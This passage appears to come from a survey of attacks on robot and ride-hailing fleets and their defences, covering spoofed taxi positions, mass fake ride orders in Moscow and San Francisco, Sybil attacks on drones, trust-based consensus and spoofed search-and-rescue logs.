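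Greedy drivers would be even harder to remove. Suppose a driver 8 minutes away claims to be at the pickup point to win the fare, then drives there and collects the passenger. The monitor records a successful pickup. If an honest taxi 3 minutes away was already on its way when the server reassigned the request, the honest taxi gets the penalty. The passenger still gets a ride, but later. Francos and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own in which taxis that just served their passengers late could make requests pile up across the fleet.

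A company could compare the arrival time implied by a taxi's reported position with the time the passenger got in, which is evidence the monitor leaves out. A driver who repeatedly reports being at the kerb 8 minutes before arriving would soon stand out, whether or not the passenger was still waiting.

### Planning ahead with a taxi that never comes

Matching taxis to current requests ignores where passengers will appear next. Francos and colleagues also tested a look-ahead method called rollout, which starts with the simple match and tries other instructions for one taxi at a time. It simulates the next 10 minutes for each instruction under 100 random samples of future demand, then picks the instruction with the lowest average cost.

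These internal simulations assume that every taxi follows the server's instructions. Suppose a liar claims to be beside a passenger who wants to go to the station. The planner predicts that the liar will drop the passenger there in 8 minutes and then be free to serve people arriving by train, so it sends an honest taxi to another district. The first passenger is never picked up, and the people at the station find no taxi either. Simple assignment would also have given the first passenger to the liar, but it would not have relied on the liar to serve the people at the station.

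Francos and colleagues use the term "planner-execution mismatch" for this gap between the fleet's predicted and actual behaviour. The mismatch explains how look-ahead planning can do worse than simple assignment while liars remain in the fleet. The usual argument that rollout improves on simple assignment relies on the simulated taxis behaving like the real ones, and a lying taxi does not behave as simulated.

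Removing the liars makes the predictions match the fleet again. In the simulations, the number of waiting passengers then fell to about the level that simple assignment achieved with the same monitor. With a 10-minute look-ahead, however, cancellations could continue after the removal, because the fleet had too little spare capacity to clear the backlog and 10 minutes was too short for the planner to manage it. With a 20-minute look-ahead, the cost levelled off.

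In a test with 49 honest taxis and one dishonest one, planning 30 minutes ahead did better than simple assignment on cost, waiting passengers and cancellations. The fleet was 40 per cent larger than the minimum. Detecting a dishonest taxi removes the source of disruption, but a fleet also needs spare taxis to recover from any disruption before detection.

### Dozens of taxis on a Moscow avenue

In attacks on two real ride-hailing services, the attackers faked ride requests instead of taxi positions. On the morning of 1 September 2022, attackers used the Russian app Yandex Taxi to order dozens of taxis to Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a major road into central Moscow. The company confirmed that "several dozen drivers received bulk orders" to the surrounding Fili district, according to Newsweek. Yandex said it detected the false orders and stopped them immediately, but by then the taxis were already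 causing a jam.

Reports differ on how long the jam lasted. According to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022), part of the road stood still for about 40 minutes. ARY News' *Dozens of taxis reach a single address after cyberattack* (2022) relays a Forbes report that the jam lasted two hours. The two-hour figure may include delays that followed the standstill. The road is often congested, so it is hard to know how much of the delay the taxis caused. Newsweek could not verify a video of the jam that had more than two million views.

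Yandex fixed the flaw the attackers had used, improved its system for detecting such orders and promised to compensate the drivers. Several Twitter accounts claiming to represent the hacker collective Anonymous took responsibility. One said the group had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer organisation formed at the start of the war. If that is true, the attackers were malicious in the strict sense that they wanted the disruption itself.

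Press accounts do not make clear whether the attackers used fake customer accounts or broke into the company's systems. In either case, they did not need to control any vehicle. Each driver received what looked like an ordinary order and could not know that dozens of others had the same one. A false taxi position is hard to detect without an outside source, but the company could see dozens of simultaneous orders to one place in its own records before any of the taxis arrived.

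### Fifty robotaxis on a dead-end street

At dusk one day in July 2025, about 50 people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco and ordered driverless taxis from Waymo at the same time. Riley Walz, the software engineer who organised the prank, made it public in October and called it the first "Waymo DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a website with requests until it cannot serve real visitors.

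According to Hoodline (2025), the place was Telegraph Hill Boulevard, the narrow road to Coit Tower, where the cars lined up bumper to bumper. Nobody got in, and according to Carscoops the cars drove away after about 10 minutes. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street* (2025) reports that Waymo charged each customer a $5 no-show fee, so the prank cost about $250 in total.

Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* that Waymo stopped offering rides until the next morning. Gadget Review's *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack* reports that the closed area covered two blocks around the street. Waymo did not respond to Hong's request for comment, and much of what is known about the event comes from Walz.

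The participants were real customers at their stated locations, and their requests were false only in implying that they would get in. Even a perfect check of accounts and positions would have found nothing wrong, as with the 99 phones that Weckert pulled through Berlin. The company could identify such customers from a record of missed rides, but only after the cars had arrived. The $5 fee may discourage careless orders, but a prankster or saboteur could easily afford it.

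Limiting how many cars the server sends into a street with one exit would have worked without any judgement about the customers. Waymo's closure of the area had a similar effect, but it also denied rides to everyone else there, which a malicious attacker would count as part of the success.

False requests can also delay passengers on other streets, because the server matches all the cars together. In the first example, suppose that passenger B does not exist. Without the false request, taxi 1 would reach A in 2 minutes. With it, the server sends taxi 1 to B and taxi 2 to A, so A waits 4 minutes, even though A's request and both taxis' positions are true. Lei and Ukkusuri study attacks that use false bookings against this kind of matching, and note that little is known about the weaknesses of such systems.

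In August 2026, Hong still used Walz's prank as the main example of a disruption aimed at robotaxis. A larger jam involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026 had no known attacker. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* reports that some cars ran out of power and had to be towed, and bystanders said that others made mistakes that held up traffic for blocks. One driver was stuck for two hours in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Waymo said that unplanned road closures had contributed. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state about the cars' part in the jam.

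Holidays like this one also make false demand harder to recognise. When a crowd leaves a fireworks display, dozens of real passengers in the same few streets may order cars within minutes. A server that treated every such cluster as an attack would refuse rides when the most people needed them. Limiting the number of cars sent to what the streets can hold avoids this problem, because even real passengers can't use a car stuck in a queue of empty ones.

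## Fake robots that draw drones away from real ones

The false orders in Moscow and San Francisco worked because a fleet sends its vehicles wherever demand appears. Fake robots can mislead drones in the same way. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studies drones that hover near a group of ground robots, for instance to give them a wireless connection. The ground robots, called clients, report their positions by radio. One attacker can report many clients that do not exist, and a drone that moves towards them gives the real clients worse service.

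Like fake cars on a navigation app, fake robots combine a Sybil attack with location spoofing. Gil and colleagues add in their 2023 survey that if the drones also collect measurements from their clients, fake clients can supply false measurements.

### Where the drones hover

Coverage here means placing drones close to the clients they serve. (It can also mean searching an area, where the danger is ground wrongly recorded as searched.) The standard objective is to choose drone positions $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that minimise

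$$H = \sum_{l=1}^{m} \int_{V_l} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|q - x_l\|^2\,\rho(q)\,dq$$

where $V_l$ is the region of points closer to drone $l$ than to any other drone. The importance $\rho(q)$ of a point $q$ is highest at the reported client positions. Each drone moves to the centre of mass of the importance in its region. The regions then change, and the drones repeat this until they stop moving.

With one drone and clients on a line, the centre of mass is the clients' average position. Real clients at 0, 2, 4 and 6 put the drone at 3. Six fake clients at 20 move it to 13.2, more than 7 units beyond the nearest real client.

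A greedy client could use the same trick to improve its own service. If the client at 6 reports three fake clients at its own position, the drone moves from 3 to about 4.3.

The defence gives each client a trust value $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies its importance by that value. If the real clients get 0.9 and the six fake ones get 0.1, the drone hovers at

$$\frac{0.9\,(0+2+4+6) + 0.1\,(6 \times 20)}{4 \times 0.9 + 6 \times 0.1} = \frac{22.8}{4.2} \approx 5.4$$

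The fake clients still have some influence because there are more of them and they are far away.

Gil and colleagues' survey describes a similar method that gives a drone with poor sensors a smaller region. It subtracts a drone's weight from the squared distance to that drone, then assigns each point to the drone with the lowest result. For drones at 0 and 10 on a line, the border is normally at 5. If the first drone's weight is 20 higher than the second's, the border moves to 6.

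### A pattern for each radio

Cryptographic keys could tie each client to one identity, but Gil and colleagues consider them hard to manage when clients keep joining and leaving. Their defence uses the physics of radio signals instead.

A drone may receive a signal both directly and by reflection from walls and objects. Measuring the power that arrives from each direction gives the drone a pattern with a peak for each path, such as one at 40 degrees for the direct path and one at 60 degrees for a reflection. Messages sent from the same radio at the same place follow the same paths and so produce the same pattern, even if they carry different names. Clients do not have to vouch for one another, whereas phones do in the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed for Waze.

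Measuring a radio signal's direction normally takes an antenna array too large for a small drone. The drone instead spins in place and takes repeated readings with two antennas on an ordinary Wi-Fi card. Software then combines the readings as if they came from a large array.

An attacker may also vary its transmission power between fake clients, which undermines defences that compare only signal strength. The drone therefore uses the ratio between its two antennas' readings, which cancels out the sender's power, as in Eryonucu and Papadimitratos's Bluetooth check.

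The trust value combines two tests:

$$\alpha_i = \beta_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - \gamma_{ij})$$

Here $\beta_i$ measures how well the direction of client $i$'s signal fits its reported position, across all the drones that receive it. The similarity $\gamma_{ij}$ is close to 1 if clients $i$ and $j$ have the same pattern. Both allow for small errors from noise.

In an invented example, a real client has $\beta = 0.95$ and a similarity of 0.01 to each of three others. Its trust value is $0.95 \times 0.99^3$, or about 0.92. A fake client has $\beta = 0.3$ and a similarity of 0.9 to each of five other fakes, so its trust value is $0.3 \times 0.1^5$, or 0.000003. Each extra identity sent from the same radio lowers the trust values of the others.

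The two tests detect different kinds of false reports. The greedy client's invented companions would pass the location test, since they report the radio's real position, but the other test would detect them because their patterns would match each other. If there is only one drone, a client that invents no companions and misreports only its distance could pass both tests, because the pattern shows only direction. A second drone hovering elsewhere would normally detect the false report, because the signal's direction would not match the reported position.

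### How much error can remain

Gil and colleagues give bounds on the average trust value of a fake client that reports a random position and of a real client:

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{\text{fake}}] \le \left(\kappa\sqrt{\hat\sigma_\theta\hat\sigma_\phi}\right)^{m} (2mk\,\sigma_\theta\sigma_\phi)^{s}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{\text{real}}] \ge 1 - c\,m\,\hat\sigma_\theta\hat\sigma_\phi \left(\kappa\sqrt{2\sigma_\theta\sigma_\phi}\right)^{mk}$$

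There are $m$ drones, $c$ clients, $s$ fake identities and $k$ signal paths, and $\kappa$ is about 1.03. The typical errors in the two measured angles, in radians, are $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_\phi$. The versions with hats also include errors in the reported positions. Let $b$ be the larger of two numbers: the upper limit for fake clients and the shortfall from 1 allowed for real ones. In expectation, each drone then ends up within

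$$\epsilon = b \times D$$

of where it would hover without an attack, where $D$ is the size of the area. If $b$ is 0.01 and the area is 10 metres long, the limit is 10 centimetres.

The bound for real clients is too optimistic. The published proof outline shows that a real client scores at least $1 - \hat\sigma$ on average for each angle in the location test. For two angles, this gives at least $(1-\hat\sigma_\theta)(1-\hat\sigma_\phi)$, but the outline replaces the product with $1 - \hat\sigma_\theta\hat\sigma_\phi$, which is larger. In the experiments, $\hat\sigma$ was about 2.7 degrees, or 0.047 radians. With one drone, the proof therefore supports a minimum average score of 0.91 on the location test, not 0.998. An exact calculation with the same noise model gives 0.987, so the mistake makes little practical difference.

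A more serious gap appears when there are several drones. If two drones serve the real clients at 0, 2, 4 and 6, their best positions without an attack are 1 and 5. Now suppose the six fake clients are at 20 and one drone starts out near them. Its region contains only fake clients, so lowering their trust from 1 to 0.1 does not move the region's centre of mass, and the drone stays at 20. The other drone has to serve all the real clients from 3, which raises their total squared distance to the nearest drone from 4 to 20.

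A better starting position would not solve this. With trust values of 0.9 and 0.1, the objective is still lower with one drone at 20 than with both near the real clients. The fakes' trust would have to fall to about 0.01 before keeping both drones near the real clients gave the lower objective. The proof does not cover this case because it compares real and fake clients only within the same region. Ignoring every client below a trust threshold would avoid the problem but could sometimes exclude a real one.

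### Tests with real drones

Gil and colleagues tested the defence with two small drones and ten wheeled robots, mostly in an 8-by-10-metre room. To measure detection, they used one drone with either ten real clients, or nine real clients and an attacker with two to nine extra identities. They treated a client as fake if its trust value was below 0.5, and compared the results with those of a method based on signal strength.

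| Attacker | Fakes caught, direction | Real clients flagged, direction | Fakes caught, strength | Real clients flagged, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

The direction method did better in almost every comparison, and its advantage was by far the largest against an attacker that varied its power. The samples were probably small. All the percentages are consistent with 27 fake and 33 real clients in each row, and if those were the counts, the difference between 96.3 and 100 per cent is one fake client.

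In the placement test, two drones served two real clients while an attacker added six fake ones. Over 12 runs, the unprotected drones ended up on average 3.77 metres from their best positions, a large error in a room that size. With the defence, the average was 0.02 metres. The defended drones did not get stuck beside the fake clients, perhaps because the fakes' measured trust was very close to zero.

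A delivery drone must instead decide whether to visit each client. In ten test layouts with two real and six fake clients, the drone flew an average of 41.78 metres when it visited every client. The average fell to 20.92 metres with the signal-strength method and 12.05 with the direction method, compared with 10.91 when the drone was given the identities of the real clients. These lengths do not show whether every real client got a delivery, since skipping one also shortens the flight. A small error in a trust value can matter much more here than in placement, because it may push a client across the threshold for a visit.

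### Open ground, several radios and aimed signals

Radio reflections make patterns easier to tell apart, so the method is weaker where there are few reflections. Gil and colleagues tested this in a chamber that absorbs them, with the drone 12 metres from a real client and an attacker. When the client and attacker were in line with the drone, each pattern had a single peak in the same direction, and the real client's trust fell far below 1. An angle of 3 degrees was enough to separate them. Adding one metal reflector to the chamber also separated them when they were in line, as did the walls of the ordinary room.

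Three degrees spans about 63 centimetres at 12 metres, but more than 5 metres at 100 metres. A drone over open ground may therefore confuse clients that are several metres apart. An attacker could exploit this by parking in line with a real client, so that the drones stop trusting that client.

An attacker with several radios in different places can use each one to support one identity whose pattern matches no other. The threat model allows more than one attacker, but the bound for fake clients assumes that all the fakes share one radio. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) treats cooperating attackers as a separate problem. Even so, the attacker needs a physical device in a different place for each convincing identity, which makes the attack more expensive.

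The threat model also assumes each attacker has only one antenna. The bounds don't cover directional antennas, which can aim a signal. By sending each identity's messages in a different direction, an attacker could presumably change which reflections reach the drone and make one radio look like several. Making all of those patterns fit the reported positions would be harder, especially for drones in different places.

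Other researchers have objected to the equipment and to the kind of guarantee it provides. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) argues that passively observing radio patterns requires bulky systems with several antennas. Its robots have one antenna and carry small tags that reflect incoming signals in turn, which supplies the missing information. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that radio noise makes any such guarantee probabilistic. For fakes that copy an existing robot, it offers a guarantee that holds with certainty, because all the copies carry the original's digital signature and the other robots can count them as one type of sender.

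### Agreeing on a value with and without trust

Trust values can also help robots agree on a common value, such as a heading. In the earlier example, honest robots with headings of 88, 90 and 92 degrees dropped one value at each extreme, but still ended up at 104 because a dishonest robot and the fake robot it invented both sent 130.

The standard version of that defence is W-MSR. Each robot discards up to $F$ values above its own and up to $F$ below it, then averages the rest. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) explains that this works against $F$ malicious robots if the network is always "$(F+1, F+1)$-robust". Roughly, this means that for any two separate groups of robots, enough members have at least $F+1$ neighbours outside their own group. Checking this is slow for a large team, so the paper proposes a simpler condition based on the smallest number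 of neighbours of any honest robot.

In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) removed the limit on the number of attackers by adding trust observations. The table compares the requirements.

| Basis for agreement | Attackers it can withstand | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Classical result, using messages alone | Fewer than half the number of separate paths between any two agents | – |
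| W-MSR | Up to $F$, with $F$ chosen in advance | A densely linked network |
| Trust observations | Any number | Honest agents linked to one another, and observations that are right on average |

With trust observations, robot $i$ gets a new value $\alpha_{ij}$ with every message from neighbour $j$. It keeps a running total,

$$B_{ij}(t) = \sum_{s=0}^{t} \left(\alpha_{ij}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

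and includes the neighbour in its average only while the total is zero or more. If honest neighbours have an average $\alpha$ of $\tfrac{1}{2} + d$, the probability of wrongly excluding one is at most $e^{-2(t+1)d^2}$. A similar limit applies to wrongly including an attacker. Individual observations can therefore be poor, as long as they lean the right way. With an average of only 0.55, the limit falls below 1 per cent after about 920 observations.

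Yemini and colleagues prove that the honest robots almost surely identify every neighbour correctly after a finite time and then agree, though possibly on the wrong value. Suppose the three honest robots include both false headings in the first round and exclude them from then on. They all compute 106 degrees in that round and keep that value, because later rounds don't use their original headings.

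One remedy is to collect trust observations before averaging. Yemini and colleagues simulated 15 honest agents and up to 30 malicious ones, each linked to every honest agent. The classical result allows at most two attackers on that network. Average trust was 0.55 for honest agents and 0.45 for malicious ones. When the agents waited 150 rounds before averaging, the remaining error was negligible in every case, including when the attackers sent values close to the honest average to avoid looking extreme. The wait was much shorter than the 920 observations in the general limit because the simulated observations varied less than that limit allows for.

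### Agreeing without a waiting period

A team that has to act at once may be unable to wait 150 rounds. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) let the robots start immediately but keep them close to their original values at first:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_t\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_t)\,\bar{x}_i(t)$$

Here $\bar{x}_i(t)$ is the average of robot $i$'s value and those of the neighbours it currently trusts. The number $\lambda_t$ starts near 1 and shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes surer of its neighbours.

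In the heading example, let $\lambda$ be 0.9 in the first round, 0.5 in the second and 0 after that. The first average again includes the false headings and is 106, but the robots move only to 89.8, 91.6 and 93.4 degrees. In the second round, they exclude both false headings and move to 89.8, 90.8 and 91.8. In the third, they agree on 90.8, less than one degree from the correct value.

If $\lambda$ shrinks slowly, the final value is more accurate but agreement takes longer. If it never shrinks to zero, the robots generally do not agree, because each is still pulled towards its own starting value. Ballotta and colleagues prove that agreement does not require a limit on the number of attackers or a dense network, and tested the method in simulated platoons of vehicles with fake members.

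Robots can also learn faster by asking neighbours they already trust. Gil and colleagues' survey reports a simulation in which robots needed fewer rounds to identify malicious neighbours when they had more neighbours in common. The survey also describes a task in which early mistakes do no lasting damage. Each robot has its own cost function, and the team looks for the value with the lowest total cost. The honest robots eventually find that value even without a waiting period, because each keeps correcting its estimate with its own cost function.

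All these results depend on trust observations that are right on average. If an honest robot's average falls below one half, perhaps because it is in line with an attacker on open ground, more observations only make its neighbours more certain that it can't be trusted. The proofs also assume that observations are independent, but Yemini and colleagues note that this may not hold when nothing moves. Repeated observations may then add little.

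Radio patterns also give trust observations for only one kind of attacker. A dishonest robot that has its own radio, reports its true position and sends a false heading would pass both tests that Gil, Kumar and colleagues designed. Francos and colleagues' 2026 taxi monitor partly addresses this by using completed pickups as well as signals. Robots agreeing on a heading have no pickups to count, but they could combine radio patterns with discarding extreme values. The radio patterns would remove most of the invented robots, leaving about as many dishonest robots as the attacker has radios. Discarding extreme values could then deal with those if there were only a few.

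## Search-and-rescue fleets that record unsearched ground as searched

A search team knows where it has looked only from its own log, which relies on the positions its drones record. If a position is wrong, the log may contain a coverage gap, which here means ground that is marked as searched although nobody has searched it. A missing hiker can't report the gap, whereas real clients can complain if fake ones draw their drone away.

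### Dividing the area and keeping the log

Search theory grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War. The first US National Search and Rescue Manual adopted it in 1959, according to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains the method, which a team of drones could apply as follows:

1. The planner outlines an area that contains every place the missing person could be and divides it into sectors.
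2. It gives each sector a probability of containing the person. These probabilities add up to 100 per cent.
3. It assigns drones to sectors.
4. If a drone finds nobody, the planner multiplies that sector's probability by the chance that the drone would have missed someone there.
5. It plans the next search from the new probabilities.

In the Coast Guard's example, a sector has a 60 per cent probability of containing the person, and the searchers have a 75 per cent chance of detecting anyone in it. If they find nobody, the sector's probability falls to 15 per cent. A false position causes harm at the fourth step, because the planner lowers the probability of the sector named in the log even if the drone was somewhere else.

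The Coast Guard got its first computerised planner for this bookkeeping in 1974, according to *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2019). Its successor, SAROPS, also allows for winds and currents that move a person in the water. *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman*, by Metron, which built parts of SAROPS, describes how the system led rescuers to a fisherman who had spent almost 12 hours in the sea.

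### Effort and the chance of detection

The chance of detecting someone in a sector depends on how much effort the team spends there relative to the sector's size. Suppose a drone detects everyone within a strip of width $W$ along its path and nobody outside it. If it flies a distance $L$ over a sector of area $A$, the ratio of effort to area is

$$C = \frac{WL}{A}$$

The Coast Guard calls $C$ the coverage factor. A drone that searches a strip 50 metres wide has to fly 20 kilometres to reach $C = 1$ in a sector of one square kilometre, which takes 33 minutes at 10 metres a second.

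If the path is random, some of the strip overlaps ground the drone has already searched. To calculate the effect, divide the path into $n$ short pieces placed independently in the sector. Each piece covers a fraction $C/n$ of the sector, so it misses the person with probability $1 - C/n$. The search fails only if every piece misses. The chance of detection is therefore

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{C}{n}\right)^{n} \approx 1 - e^{-C}$$

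when $n$ is large. Accurately spaced parallel tracks do better because they waste less effort. The table compares random search with two kinds of parallel search. The middle row uses a standard model of human eyesight, in which the chance of detection falls with distance.

| Type of search | $C = 1$ | $C = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random path | 63% | 86% |
| Parallel tracks, visual detection | 79% | 99% |
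| Parallel tracks, perfect detection within the strip | 100% | 100% |

The Coast Guard treats the random formula as the lower limit for an organised search. It recommends the formula once typical position errors reach the width of the strip, and argues that it may be the most realistic choice for real operations in general. An attacker could therefore reduce the chance of detection from 79 per cent towards 63 per cent just by making a drone's position wander by about 50 metres, without moving the drone to another sector.

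### One sector searched twice

Suppose the missing person is equally likely to be in sector A or sector B, and the team sends one drone to each with $C = 1$. The chance of success is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - e^{-1}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - e^{-1}) \approx 0.63$$

Now suppose counterfeit satellite signals make the second drone fly over sector A while it records positions in sector B. Sector A gets twice the effort and sector B gets none, so the chance becomes

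$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - e^{-2}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 \approx 0.43$$

The second pass over A adds only 12 percentage points, whereas a first pass over B would have added 32. The same error does more harm when the drones search better. With accurate parallel tracks and visual detection, it reduces the chance from 79 to 49 per cent.

The 43 per cent figure overstates the chance of success because it counts every detection as a success. If the spoofed drone detects the person in sector A, it reports a position in sector B, and rescuers may go to the wrong place. The chance that the unspoofed drone detects the person and reports the right position is only 32 per cent.

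If neither drone finds anyone, the error in the log also misdirects the next search. The probability left in sector A is $0.5 \times e^{-2}$, or 0.068, while sector B still has its original 0.5. Sector B therefore holds $0.5/0.568$, or 88 per cent, of what remains. But the log shows equal effort in each sector, so the planner rates them equally likely and again sends one drone to each. This gives the second search a 63 per cent chance of success if both positions are now correct. With a correct log, the planner would send both drones to sector B, for a 76 per cent chance.

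Persistent spoofing is worse. The next table shows the results if the second drone repeats sector A in every search. For comparison, the last column shows the results if jamming grounds the second drone each time, leaving the team with only one drone but a correct log.

| Searches completed | Chance of success according to the spoofed log | True chance with spoofing | True chance with jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
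| 1 | 63% | 43% | 32% |
| 2 | 86% | 49% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 75% |

Jamming does more harm in the first search because the team loses a drone that would at least have searched sector A again. From the second search on, spoofing does more harm because the spoofed team never searches the neglected sector, while the jammed team's planner has a correct log and sends its one working drone there.

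In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, the mathematician Liang Hong (2026) distinguishes between the chance of success calculated from a planner's beliefs and the chance given where the missing person actually is. In the spoofed search, the true chance after one search is 86 per cent if the person is in sector A and zero if the person is in sector B. Hong proves that under an optimal plan both probabilities approach 100 per cent as the search continues. The proof assumes that the searchers carry out the plan. If the spoofing persists, they never search sector B, so a person there is never found.

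The Coast Guard uses the cumulative chance of success to help decide whether to continue a search. After three spoofed searches, the logged chance is 95 per cent, so a team might stop even though sector B then holds more than 99 per cent of the remaining probability.

The Coast Guard also warns that a high figure without a find may mean the team is looking in the wrong place. Suppose the planner initially put the risk that one drone was repeatedly searching the wrong sector at 5 per cent. Three failed searches are about ten times as likely if it was, so they raise the risk to about 35 per cent. Failure alone does not show that a position was false, because the missing person may have been outside the search area.

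Swapping the drones between searches is a simple precaution. If the fault is in one drone, the swap sends the other to sector B and raises the true chance after two searches from 49 per cent to at least 75 per cent. Swapping would not help if a counterfeit transmitter misled every drone sent to sector B.

An attacker could also shift a drone's recorded position by much less than a whole sector. A constant error of 100 metres across a sector one kilometre wide leaves a tenth of it unsearched. Francos and colleagues modelled smaller shifts as harder to detect in their taxi fleet. The same trade-off would apply here, because a smaller shift would be harder to detect but would leave less ground unsearched.

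### Robots that report a path they are not following

A dishonest drone may report that it has searched a sector when it hasn't, whereas a drone with a deceived receiver at least tries to search the right one. In *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks* (2019), Wardega, Tron and Li studied a closely related case, in which a compromised robot leaves its planned path while reporting that it is still following it, and tries to enter a forbidden zone unnoticed. They mainly had factories in mind, but also named search and rescue with several drones as an application.

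The defence uses the other robots as witnesses. To stay hidden, the compromised robot $i$ needs a path $y$ on which every other robot sees it exactly when the plan says it should:

$$\varphi(x_j^t, x_i^t) \iff \varphi(x_j^t, y^t) \qquad \text{for every other robot } j \text{ and time } t$$

Here $x_i^t$ and $x_j^t$ are the robots' planned positions at time $t$, and $\varphi$ is true if a robot in the first position can see one in the second. The path must also reach the forbidden zone, avoid collisions and stay within the robot's normal limits of movement.

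Most ordinary plans leave such a path open. Wardega, Tron and Li planned routes for three to eleven robots on grids of 8 by 8 cells, where robots could see one another only from adjacent cells. Between 89 and 98 per cent of the plans were vulnerable, depending on the number of robots. On a set of mostly larger grids with obstacles, 94 to 100 per cent were vulnerable. When robots could move freely instead of from cell to cell, 117 of 120 plans were vulnerable. Crowded plans tended to be safer because robots saw one another more often. This puts search teams at a disadvantage, since they spread out to cover more ground.

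### Plans that make robots see one another

Wardega, Tron and Li then searched for plans that leave no hidden path open. In logical form, they looked for a plan $x$ such that

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \big(\text{IsPlan}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{Attacks}(y, x)\big)$$

This means $x$ gets every robot to its goal and no path $y$ is a successful attack on it. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole plan, including which robots will be watching at each moment. It covers only one compromised robot and relies on the others to report what they see.

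Finding such plans takes a lot of computing. The table shows results for 50 random problems of each size, with a two-hour limit on the search for a safe plan.

| Grid | Robots | Ordinary plan already safe | New safe plan found | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 43 |

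The failures show that the method was too slow for a rescue team that has to replan after every failed search. Safe plans may not be rare on larger grids, since the program stopped before it had an answer. Safe plans may also require detours. For example, robots with goals in different rooms have to travel together for much of the way.

In *HoLA Robots*, Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) kept the ordinary plan but limited how much of it the robots know. Every robot reports the others it sees, and a central planner announces only a few future steps at a time. Before each announcement, the planner checks that for every route a robot could take into a forbidden zone, another robot would notice it in at least one possible continuation of the plan, so a compromised robot can never be certain of staying hidden.

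This prevents attacks by any number of compromised robots if they act independently and leave their paths only when they are certain to go undetected. Checking the announcements took about two minutes on average for 100 robots, which is much faster than searching for an attack-proof plan.

A bolder attacker may take the risk. In simulations on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, a planner that relied on robots' own position reports missed almost every bold attack. With sightings and limited announcements, it missed 22 per cent when there were 100 robots, and more with smaller teams because their members meet less often. Attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time when robots went unseen for fewer than 15 steps at a time, but about 70 per cent when a robot could go unseen for 40. A hundred robots occupy about one in eight of the grid's free cells, a far higher density than drones would have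 in a search area.

Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, applied mutual observation to robots that move freely and map an area, a task closer to search. Three robots explored a space 10 metres square, in simulation and on a physical test bed. The robots could not meet the security rules until the researchers added a fixed checkpoint. Even then, the rules kept the robots so busy meeting one another that they left one corner unexplored.

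The planner can at least identify this kind of gap and send a robot there later. Yang and Tron removed the gap by adding robots that move between the explorers as witnesses. The explorers could then return to their best routes, but the plan needed three extra robots, about as many as there were explorers.

When a witness reports a violation, the team also has to decide whom to believe, since a dishonest robot can accuse an honest one. In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), the robots pass every accusation on to one another, and each runs the same procedure to match accusers with the robots they accuse and block both members of each pair. The team can thus lose an honest robot when it blocks a dishonest one, and a small search team may not be able to spare it. The honest robots eventually agree on which robots to block, provided that accusations can still reach all of them when some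 robots refuse to forward messages.

### Showing that a drone was in its sector

All these plans aim to keep robots out of forbidden zones. A search team instead needs to know that a drone visited the places it logged, and sightings are much weaker evidence of that. If teammates see a drone at the edge of sector B at the start and end of its half-hour search, it could have hovered there the whole time.

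Yang and Tron's geometry shows when sightings would be enough. Suppose witnesses see a drone at point $q_1$ at time $t_1$ and at point $q_2$ at time $t_2$. If its top speed is $v$, it can have visited a point $q$ in between only if

$$d(q_1, q) + d(q, q_2) \le v\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

where $d$ is distance. The points that satisfy this form an ellipse. If the sightings are 1,000 metres apart and the drone needs all 100 seconds between them at 10 metres a second, the ellipse shrinks to a straight line, and the drone must have flown along it. If it has 120 seconds, it could have strayed up to 332 metres to the side. Even one spare second allows about 71 metres, more than the width of the 50-metre strip in the earlier example.

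Proving a whole search this way would require a witness at both ends of every track and drones that always fly at full speed, and it still would not prove that the camera was on.

Searching the ground again would usually not expose a false record either. The robots that Anand and Pappas studied could expose one by measuring the same cell again. In a search, however, "nobody here" is the correct entry for almost every piece of ground, even if the drone never went there, so a second drone that also finds nobody does not contradict the first. The team would have to ask the first drone for pictures of its sector and compare them with pictures from a trusted drone.

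### Measuring the distances between drones

A drone deceived by fake signals can help correct its own position. In *Range-based Multi-Robot Integrity Monitoring Against Cyberattacks and Faults*, Vijay, Pant and colleagues (2024) use measured distances between robots to detect a false position, identify the affected robot and estimate the error in its position.

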